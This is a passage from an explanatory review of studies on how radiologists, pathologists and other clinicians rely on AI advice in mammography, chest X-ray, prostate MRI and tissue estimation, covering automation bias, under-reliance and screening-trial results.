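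| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the test set's 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, beat that score, and only slightly.

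The least experienced radiologists could hardly tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They chose the suggested category about 80% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they gave a wrong answer about 80% of the time, though some of those answers may have differed from the suggestion. They were also much more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. In a clinic, following such suggestions would lead mainly to unnecessary tests.

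Dratsch told RSNA, in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, that he had expected wrong advice to affect the less experienced radiologists but was surprised that it also affected the most experienced ones. The size of the effect on any of them is uncertain because nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and it includes mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so an unaided group would probably have scored well below 100%. We can also learn little about screening from the overall scores, because the researchers planted the errors.

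Pesapane's group ran a smaller experiment that did include an unaided reading. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the program. The researchers had moved 30% of the program's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. When the advice came first, radiologists followed these altered suggestions in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own answer first, they abandoned a correct answer for the altered suggestion in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

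The second figure counts negative consultations directly. It understates r(−), the rate at which people give up a right answer after seeing wrong advice, because some of the 180 first answers must have been wrong already. Radiologists working alone were right on 86.2% of the cases with unaltered advice. If they did equally well on the cases with altered advice, about 155 of their first answers were right and r(−) was about 39%.

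With the heatmaps, both rates of following wrong advice fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the heatmaps always came in the last session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often than the most experienced (41.7% against 30.0% when the advice came first). This agrees with Dratsch, but each experience group had only two people.

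### Cancers that the software did not mark

In both of those experiments, the radiologists received a suggestion they could check. In screening, the more dangerous mistake is often the AI's failure to mark a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested whether 10 readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme would repeat that mistake.

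The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program that marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100.

The researchers chose the cases so that the program would often be wrong. It marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed the other 14. It also put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

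| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the program missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with false marks | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader went from finding 10 of the 14 cancers that the program missed to finding five or six. Because the same experienced readers had caught most of these cancers six weeks earlier, this comparison is much closer than Dratsch's to a count of negative consultations.

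The program's low threshold may have made readers more likely to trust the absence of a mark. A program with a threshold of 10 out of 100 marks many healthy breasts, so a reader can reasonably assume that an unmarked area is especially safe. That assumption works in ordinary screening, where few unmarked areas contain cancer. It failed in this test because the researchers had deliberately selected cases with cancer in unmarked areas.

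The rise in specificity is harder to explain, because false alarms should lead readers to recall more healthy women. One reason is that the readers were already recalling far too many. The typical reader, working alone, had a specificity of 21%, recalling 11 of the 14 healthy women, whereas the Swedish programme recalls about 2% of everyone it screens. Readers become more suspicious when a test set contains many cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that radiologists reading such a set without AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. AI support then lowered their sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%, the same combination that Taib and colleagues found.

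The scores on the marks probably helped too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the program placed three false marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the program. The study counts these marks as false alarms, but a reader already worried about the area could take such a low score as reassurance.

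Readers may therefore have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the software from other changes between the rounds. A general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity on both the 26 cancers the program marked and the 14 it missed, whereas automation bias would have lowered it only on the 14.

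The eye-tracking data give some support to automation bias. On cancers that the program missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, which the researchers interpret as reduced search. On mammograms of healthy women with false marks, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it, which they interpret as a quicker, more superficial look at the marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only when the program was wrong.

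Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, seems to overstate the evidence in writing that the eye tracking explained the mechanism. Fixations became only about 6% less frequent, while sensitivity fell by about 45% in relative terms. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

 

The readers had little previous experience with AI, and the study tested only one program. Daily use could change the result in either direction. Radiologists might learn which cancers their program tends to miss. They might also grow so used to good performance that they overlook a decline after a software update, as Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns in an accompanying editorial.

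### A program that is usually right

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) also used eye tracking in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, but did not fill the test with cases the AI program got wrong. Twelve breast radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both alone and with the program, Transpara.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
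|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast that readers looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |

The area under the curve improved clearly. This is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity and specificity also rose, but each gain could be due to chance.

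With AI, these radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer looking at the cancer. Gommers told RSNA, in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), that low scores probably reassured them and high scores prompted a second look. Taib's readers also seem to have searched less when the program gave them no reason to look. Searching less saves effort when the unmarked tissue is healthy, but it can lead radiologists to miss a cancer the program didn't mark.

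The radiologists still gained less from the program than they could have. In an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out that the program alone outperformed the radiologists using it, so the advice produced augmentation but not synergy. Wolfe adds that the program could have cleared half of the healthy women in this set without missing any of the cancers. The set included only 75 cancers, though, so a program that misses one cancer in 50 on average would have a fair chance of missing none of them.

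Less specialised readers may benefit more from AI. In a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists, AI raised the general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about the specialists' level, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*. Povyakalo likewise found that the older software helped weaker readers, though the gain was much smaller.

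### Results from screening trials

The MASAI trial tested AI in a working screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

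| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's mammograms also required 44% fewer readings, as Sánchez notes in his review of the trial.

The trial's most relevant result for omission errors is the rate of interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. When the software gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist might read the mammogram, and that radiologist could also see the score. If this had caused many extra misses, the rate of interval cancers should have risen. It was 12% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it does rule out an increase of more than 20%, the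 limit the researchers had set in advance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48).

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which is somewhat reassuring because cancers in situ are more likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

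MASAI's better results are compatible with the large losses Taib and colleagues measured, because software misses far fewer cancers in practice than it did in their test. *AI effective at detecting advanced breast cancer, but misses some cases* (Oncology Tech and AI, 2025) reports a miss rate of 14% in a study of screening mammograms. The table shows how much overall sensitivity would fall if readers always lost 32 percentage points on cancers the software missed, and how much they would have to gain on the other cancers to offset that loss.

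| Share of cancers the software misses | Overall loss of sensitivity | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (Taib's test) | 11.2 points | 17.2 points |
| 14% (the screening study) | 4.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 5% (hypothetical) | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |

If the software misses 14% of cancers, a gain of just over five points on the cancers it marks would cancel out the loss on those it misses. Radiologists in MASAI could therefore have made a substantial number of omission errors despite the overall gain of 6.7 points. The trial cannot show how many they made, because it compared two whole systems and did not record what each radiologist would have decided without the software.

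The true loss is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the cancers software misses are often hard for people too. Readers can lose 32 points only on cancers they would otherwise have found. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reported a median human error rate of 62.6% on the lesions its AI failed to locate, so readers found about 37% of them. If readers lost the same proportion of those as Taib's readers did, detection would fall by about 17 points on the cancers the software misses and 2.4 points overall.

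Radiologists in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, may instead have given the software too little weight. Two radiologists and a program each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how often they recalled women and how many of those women had cancer.

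| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| The program only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the program | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The program and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| The program and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The radiologists were much more likely to recall women flagged by two colleagues than women flagged by one colleague and the program, although cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled from the second group. They recalled only about one in 20 of the women flagged by the program alone, but more than a fifth of those recalled had cancer.

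These figures suggest under-reliance but do not prove it. The radiologists may have recalled the few flagged women whose mammograms showed visible signs of cancer and correctly dismissed the other flags. The recalled women would then have had a high cancer rate even if recalling more women would have found no more cancers. The researchers acknowledge that the mammograms flagged only by the program may have contained less obvious signs. They planned to count the interval cancers among women the radiologists decided not to recall, to learn how many of the dismissed flags had been right.

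## Radiologists reading chest X-rays and prostate scans

In ScreenTrustCAD, nobody could tell how many of the flags that radiologists dismissed were correct. Experiments on chest X-rays and prostate scans give a better idea, because the researchers had a diagnosis to check each case against and knew what radiologists concluded without the AI. In both, radiologists shifted their conclusions towards the AI's output, but by less than its accuracy seemed to justify.

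### Chest X-rays with AI, with patient history, or with both

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists worked under four setups, seeing the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each of several medical conditions. For each condition, the radiologists used a slider to give their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

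Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 different cases, 15 under each condition. Another 33 each read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 each read 50 cases, first without the AI and then with it. In the two smaller groups, the researchers could compare a radiologist's opinions of the same patient with and without AI.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case with the patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with those specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy patches in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

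Across all conditions, the radiologists' treatment decisions matched the specialists' verdict 73.2% of the time. The AI's area under the curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's opinion would have reached 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Without AI or patient history, their probabilities were 0.226 away from the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. AI predictions changed that distance by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, while patient history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%.

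A patient's history helps because it contains evidence that is not in the image. A cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the likely cause is an infection. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI's prediction came from the X-ray the radiologist was already looking at, so much of the information it provided was not new.

The average also hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, and less accurate when it gave a mid-range probability. The AI improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction might gain nothing in some of these groups, but would not lose accuracy in any.

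### The correct way to combine two opinions

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest to apply to odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence occurs in patients with the condition as in patients without it.

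Suppose that 15% of patients have an airspace opacity, and that 24% of those patients get an AI score of 30%, compared with 10% of patients without an opacity. The likelihood ratio for that score is 2.4. If nothing else is known about a patient, the score raises the probability of an opacity from 15% to 30%.

Suppose a radiologist has seen a faint shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance of an opacity at 50%, which is odds of 1. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 would give a probability of 71%. This is too high because the AI's score depends on the same shadow and isn't separate evidence. Healthy patients with a faint shadow will get a score of 30% much more often than other healthy patients, say 40% of the time. If patients with an opacity still get it 24% of the time, then among 1,000 patients whom the radiologist puts at 50%, 120 of the 500 with an opacity and 200 of the 500 without one will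 get that score. A score of 30% should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate from 50% to 120 out of 320, or 37.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from the correct answer with a formula that is equivalent to:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^b

A correct reader has b and d equal to 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen, here 0.6 (24% divided by 40%). A reader who underweights the AI has b smaller than d; the table uses b = 0.25 and d = 1. A reader who treats the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen uses the wrong ratio, here 2.4. The table also includes a second invented score, 2%, with a ratio of 0.2 for patients with such a shadow and 0.12 for patients in general.

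| How the radiologist combines the evidence | Probability after an AI score of 30% | Probability after an AI score of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 50% | 50% |
| Combines correctly | 37.5% | 17% |
| Underweights the AI | 47% | 40% |
| Treats the AI as independent | 71% | 11% |
| Makes both errors | 55% | 37% |

A radiologist who only underweights the AI's prediction moves their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI still helps a little. Treating the prediction as independent can move the estimate in the wrong direction. A radiologist who makes both errors raises their estimate from 50% to 55% when the right answer is 37.5%, but their estimate still improves when the AI gives a probability close to zero that the condition is present.

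The radiologists in the experiment behaved much as the last row describes. In the model that best fitted their answers, they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. When the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, the correct ratio and the one that assumes independence pointed in opposite directions, and the AI made the radiologists less accurate in those readings. They were double counting, as in Amin and colleagues' theoretical model.

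Underweighting is a form of under-reliance, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". Trying to fix this by persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. In the example, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still treated it as independent would go from 55% to 71%, further from the right answer.

The estimates rest on strong assumptions, because the researchers had to infer what each radiologist saw in the X-ray from the probabilities the radiologist reported. They did not preregister this part of the analysis. The AI's advantage also depends on whose readings are treated as correct. Measured against the other participants' unaided readings, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those readings were made with the patient's history. By that standard, discounting the AI's advice looks more reasonable. The Mount Sinai specialists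 are probably better judges, but they had the patient's history and the AI did not, which puts the AI at a disadvantage when it is measured against them.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction should decide each case of airspace opacity, given the AI's score. If missing a case is treated as serious enough, the best policy uses radiologists in 51% of cases and doesn't show them the prediction in most of those. Coauthor Pranav Rajpurkar has since argued, together with Eric Topol, for separating the roles of radiologists and AI, and he told RSNA in 2025 that medicine was "stuck between distrust and dependence". The calculation assumes that radiologists would read as before, though they might behave differently if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases.

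### Prostate scans

A biopsy can settle whether a man has prostate cancer, so experiments on prostate MRI have a firmer standard for judging radiologists' answers. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight practising radiologists from the United States and Europe read 75 prostate MRI scans, 23 of them from men with clinically significant cancer. The radiologists first decided whether cancer was present. They then saw the AI's yes-or-no answer, with an outline of any suspicious area, and could change their decision.

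Working alone, the radiologists were right on 63.2% of scans. With the AI they were right on 66.2%, while the AI alone was right on 69.3%. On average, each radiologist disagreed with the AI on 22.6 scans and switched to its answer on 4.6 of them. Chen and colleagues published results detailed enough to fill in all four cases for the 600 readings.

| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Readings | Right after seeing the AI |
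|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 307 | 304 |
| Wrong | Right | 109 | 29 |
| Right | Wrong | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 112 | 0 |

The radiologists accepted 27% of the useful corrections and 11% of the harmful ones, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and the advice helped them. But they finished below the AI because they refused 80 corrections that would have made them right and avoided only 64 errors by rejecting wrong advice. One radiologist also abandoned three right answers that the AI agreed with, which the formula for net effect assumes never happens. The best possible result was 81.3%.

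In the 112 readings where both the radiologist and the AI were wrong, the radiologists kept every wrong answer. Of these, 99 were false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies. The published results do not report confidence separately for this group, so they cannot be used to determine how much false confirmation occurred.

Chen and colleagues blame under-reliance for the gap between the assisted radiologists and the AI. The gap in this first experiment could be due to chance, but it was statistically significant on the 50 scans they reused in a second experiment.

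At least a month later, the same radiologists saw their own results, the AI's results and a count of how many of their switches had been right. They then read 100 scans with the AI's answer on the screen from the start and scored 69.6%, against 76.0% for the AI. On the 50 repeated scans, their accuracy with AI was 64.7%, slightly lower than the 65.7% they scored the first time. Feedback and an earlier view of the AI's answer did not bring the radiologists up to the AI's accuracy, though the experiment changed both at once and cannot separate their effects.

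The feedback also did not improve the radiologists' opinion of the AI. Their average rating of its accuracy fell from 2.4 out of 5 after the first experiment to 2.1 after the second, and their trust fell from 3 to 2.5. Some complained that it was too sensitive in areas without cancer. Yet in the first experiment, the AI correctly cleared 63.5% of the men without significant cancer, while the radiologists alone cleared 56.5%. People may notice a machine's false alarms more readily than their own, especially when they see the biopsy results only as a summary.

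Other prostate studies mostly found similar gains. Twilt (2025), in *AI-assisted vs unassisted identification of prostate cancer in magnetic resonance images*, reports that AI raised readers' sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, with larger benefits for non-experts. According to Consultant360's *Multinational Study*, the 61 readers came from 17 countries, and the AI alone outperformed them even when they used it. In a study of 646 men, Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, found that four doctors rarely abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI output and more often corrected their own wrong judgements. However, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no significant difference in diagnostic performance with AI, although residents often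 changed their scores after seeing its output.

### A deliberately biased model and its heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, found a much larger harm from following advice. They asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each written case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

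The clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see heatmaps as explanations of the predictions.

| Advice | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
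|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps were meant to expose the bias. For example, a model that estimates age from an X-ray may rely on bone density, so its heatmap can highlight bones when the diagnosis depends on the lungs. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong warning sign, the kind of flaw that explanations can reveal. Developers can look for such flaws across many patients, but a clinician with one patient has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and then return to their own diagnosis.

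Few of Jabbour's clinicians seem to have done so. With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore have helped moderately, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11.3-point drop in accuracy that the biased model caused without them. Practice may explain part of Pesapane's more favourable result for heatmaps on mammograms. Jabbour's study tested heatmaps more fairly because it used random assignment, although its participants were hospital clinicians who do not specialise in reading images.

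A heatmap also shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's diagnosis. Unlike a language model's written explanation, it cannot give a reason. It may highlight the correct part of the lung when the diagnosis is wrong, and the clinician may then take the highlighting as support for the error.

Half of the AI advice in the experiment came from the biased model, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. Based on the effects measured without heatmaps, the gains from the standard model and the losses from the biased model would cancel out if the biased model made about a fifth of the predictions.

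### Too little trust and too much

The clinicians in Jabbour's study lost far more accuracy from biased advice than they gained from standard advice, but this does not show that they followed bad advice more readily than good. They were already right on 73% of diagnoses, so misleading advice could turn many more answers from right to wrong than correct advice could turn from wrong to right.

Under-reliance and automation bias can also come from the same habit. A person who gives every prediction a moderate weight, whatever its quality, will refuse some corrections when the AI is right and accept some errors when it is wrong, and the radiologists in Chen's study did both. Experiments can reach opposite conclusions about people who behave in the same way, because using an accurate AI's ordinary output gives them many chances to refuse good advice, while planting errors gives them many chances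 to follow bad advice.

Radiologists responded to the AI differently. One of Chen's radiologists changed their answer in six of eight disagreements with the AI, and another in two of 23. In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit, according to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. They also weren't simply afraid of being sued for a missed diagnosis, because they lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

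*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared doctors with an AI model on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on the easier X-rays, and the doctors were more accurate on the difficult ones. Each was often right where the other lacked confidence, so their errors were partly complementary. A doctor who gives the AI the same weight on every X-ray will trust it too little on the easy ones and too much on the difficult ones.

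Changes to the display have had less effect than one might expect. In Agarwal's study, radiologists gained no more accuracy from the AI when they gave their own reading first than when they saw its prediction from the start. Chen's study gave radiologists feedback on the AI's overall accuracy, and Jabbour's heatmaps showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced a prediction. None of these displays showed how often the AI gives the same score to healthy patients whose X-rays show a similar shadow, which is the figure the radiologist in the worked example needed.

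## Pathologists' estimates and simulated treatment trials

Chen's prostate study did not establish whether an AI's agreement makes people more confident in a wrong answer. An experiment with pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, tested for this false confirmation directly. Other experiments used invented diseases to test whether people keep repeating an AI's errors after they stop using it, and whether doctors notice when their patients' recoveries contradict the AI's advice.

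### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, DNA from normal cells can hide a mutation, causing a false negative. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists judge by eye and often disagree. Cells also vary greatly in size, so a tumour can fill much of an image while making up a much smaller share of the cells.

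Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this percentage on 20 images. They first worked alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with predictions from a program that detects and classifies cells. None of the program's errors were planted. About half of its predictions were highly accurate, while others were far off because many of the images came from collections unlike the one it was trained on. Its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate in 297 of the 560 cases and further away in 234.

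With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. However, a more accurate estimate changes what the laboratory should do only if it crosses the 25% threshold. To count negative consultations, the researchers therefore treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. By that standard, experts replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in 38 cases and corrected a wrong answer in 29.

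The 38 negative consultations are 7% of all 560 judgements made with the AI. This is not r(−), the rate at which experts gave way to wrong advice, because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 images, the experts would have had at most 112 chances to abandon a right answer, and would have done so in at least a third of them.

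On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all 38. An expert who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

For half of the images, the experts had a 10-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Negative consultations made up 19 of 280 judgements both with the countdown and without it. But in those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

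Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts made larger mistakes because they moved further towards the AI's number. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its answer, reliance across all the images rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. The difference in the size of the mistakes is less certain, because it is based on only 19 widely varying cases in each condition and could easily be due to chance.

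The experts relied more on the AI when its prediction was closer to the truth than their own first estimate. In those cases it had a weight of 0.74 in their final answer, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates their ability to tell good advice from bad, because an expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would tend to do better on a second attempt even without the AI, and the new estimate would then fall closer to an accurate prediction. Experts with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI less than those with under five, by about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1.

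### When the AI repeats the expert's error

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment to look for false confirmation. Because an AI and an expert rarely give exactly the same wrong percentage, they measured how close the two were. They took 216 judgements in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's prediction and the expert's final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For every 10 points between the AI's prediction and the first estimate, about six remained between the prediction and the final estimate. The final estimate was therefore closest to the AI's prediction when the expert's first estimate was already close to it.

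An expert with no bias towards agreement would produce the same pattern. Someone who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate leaves 61% of the original distance, however large it was. The researchers recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to estimate how much weight the experts gave each number.

| AI's prediction | Judgements | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of AI's prediction | Average confidence, 1 to 5 |
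|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the first estimate | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

In all these cases, the expert's estimate was more than five points off both before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced experts more, and left them more confident, when it supported their mistakes.

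The evidence for greater influence is weak. It is hard to tell which of two close numbers a third is following, so the weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17. The gap between 0.60 and 0.43 is no larger than its uncertainty. The first group also includes only cases in which the AI was wrong in the same direction as the expert, while the second includes cases in which the AI was right.

The difference in confidence is closer to what false confirmation means, but it could also arise because some images look clearer than others. Clearer images would make experts more confident and also bring their estimates closer to the AI's. A better test would compare each expert's confidence in the same image before and after they saw an AI estimate that agreed with their own.

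The link between the two distances was weaker with the countdown (0.56) than without it (0.65). The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen false confirmation, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe. To explain the weaker link, they suggest that automation bias dominates when time is short, so experts follow the AI whether or not its output matches their own judgment.

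A simpler explanation is that the fall from 0.65 to 0.56 reflects the same increase in reliance that the main analysis found. Both figures come from the first analysis, in which the coefficient is the share of the original distance that remains, so experts moved 44% of the way towards the AI, up from 35%. The change is therefore little evidence about whether agreement has a special effect.

Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rikard Rosenbacke (2024) in which doctors used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong answer when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Like Chen's results, this shows that errors shared by a doctor and an AI usually go uncorrected. But most doctors working alone would also have kept their first answer. To measure the harm from the AI's agreement, researchers would need a comparison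 group without that agreement and an outcome such as whether the doctor orders a further test.

### Errors that outlast the advice

People who learn from an AI's answers may keep making its errors after they stop using it. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from an AI that consistently made the same kind of mistake. They could do the task well unaided, but many followed the AI's wrong answers and continued to make the same errors when they later worked alone.

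In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning could prevent this. Participants had to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, which depended only on whether most of the cells were dark or light. In the first experiment, the AI mislabelled all 10 samples with 40% dark cells and labelled the other 50 correctly. The 175 students then classified 25 samples without the AI.

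Before starting, some students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others learned that 80% were correct, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy. The table compares the students' errors on samples with 40% and 60% dark cells. The two kinds of sample are about equally hard, but the AI had always labelled the 60% samples correctly.

| What students were told | Errors at 40% dark, with AI | Errors at 40% dark, after AI | Errors at 60% dark, after AI |
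|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% | 3% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 5% |

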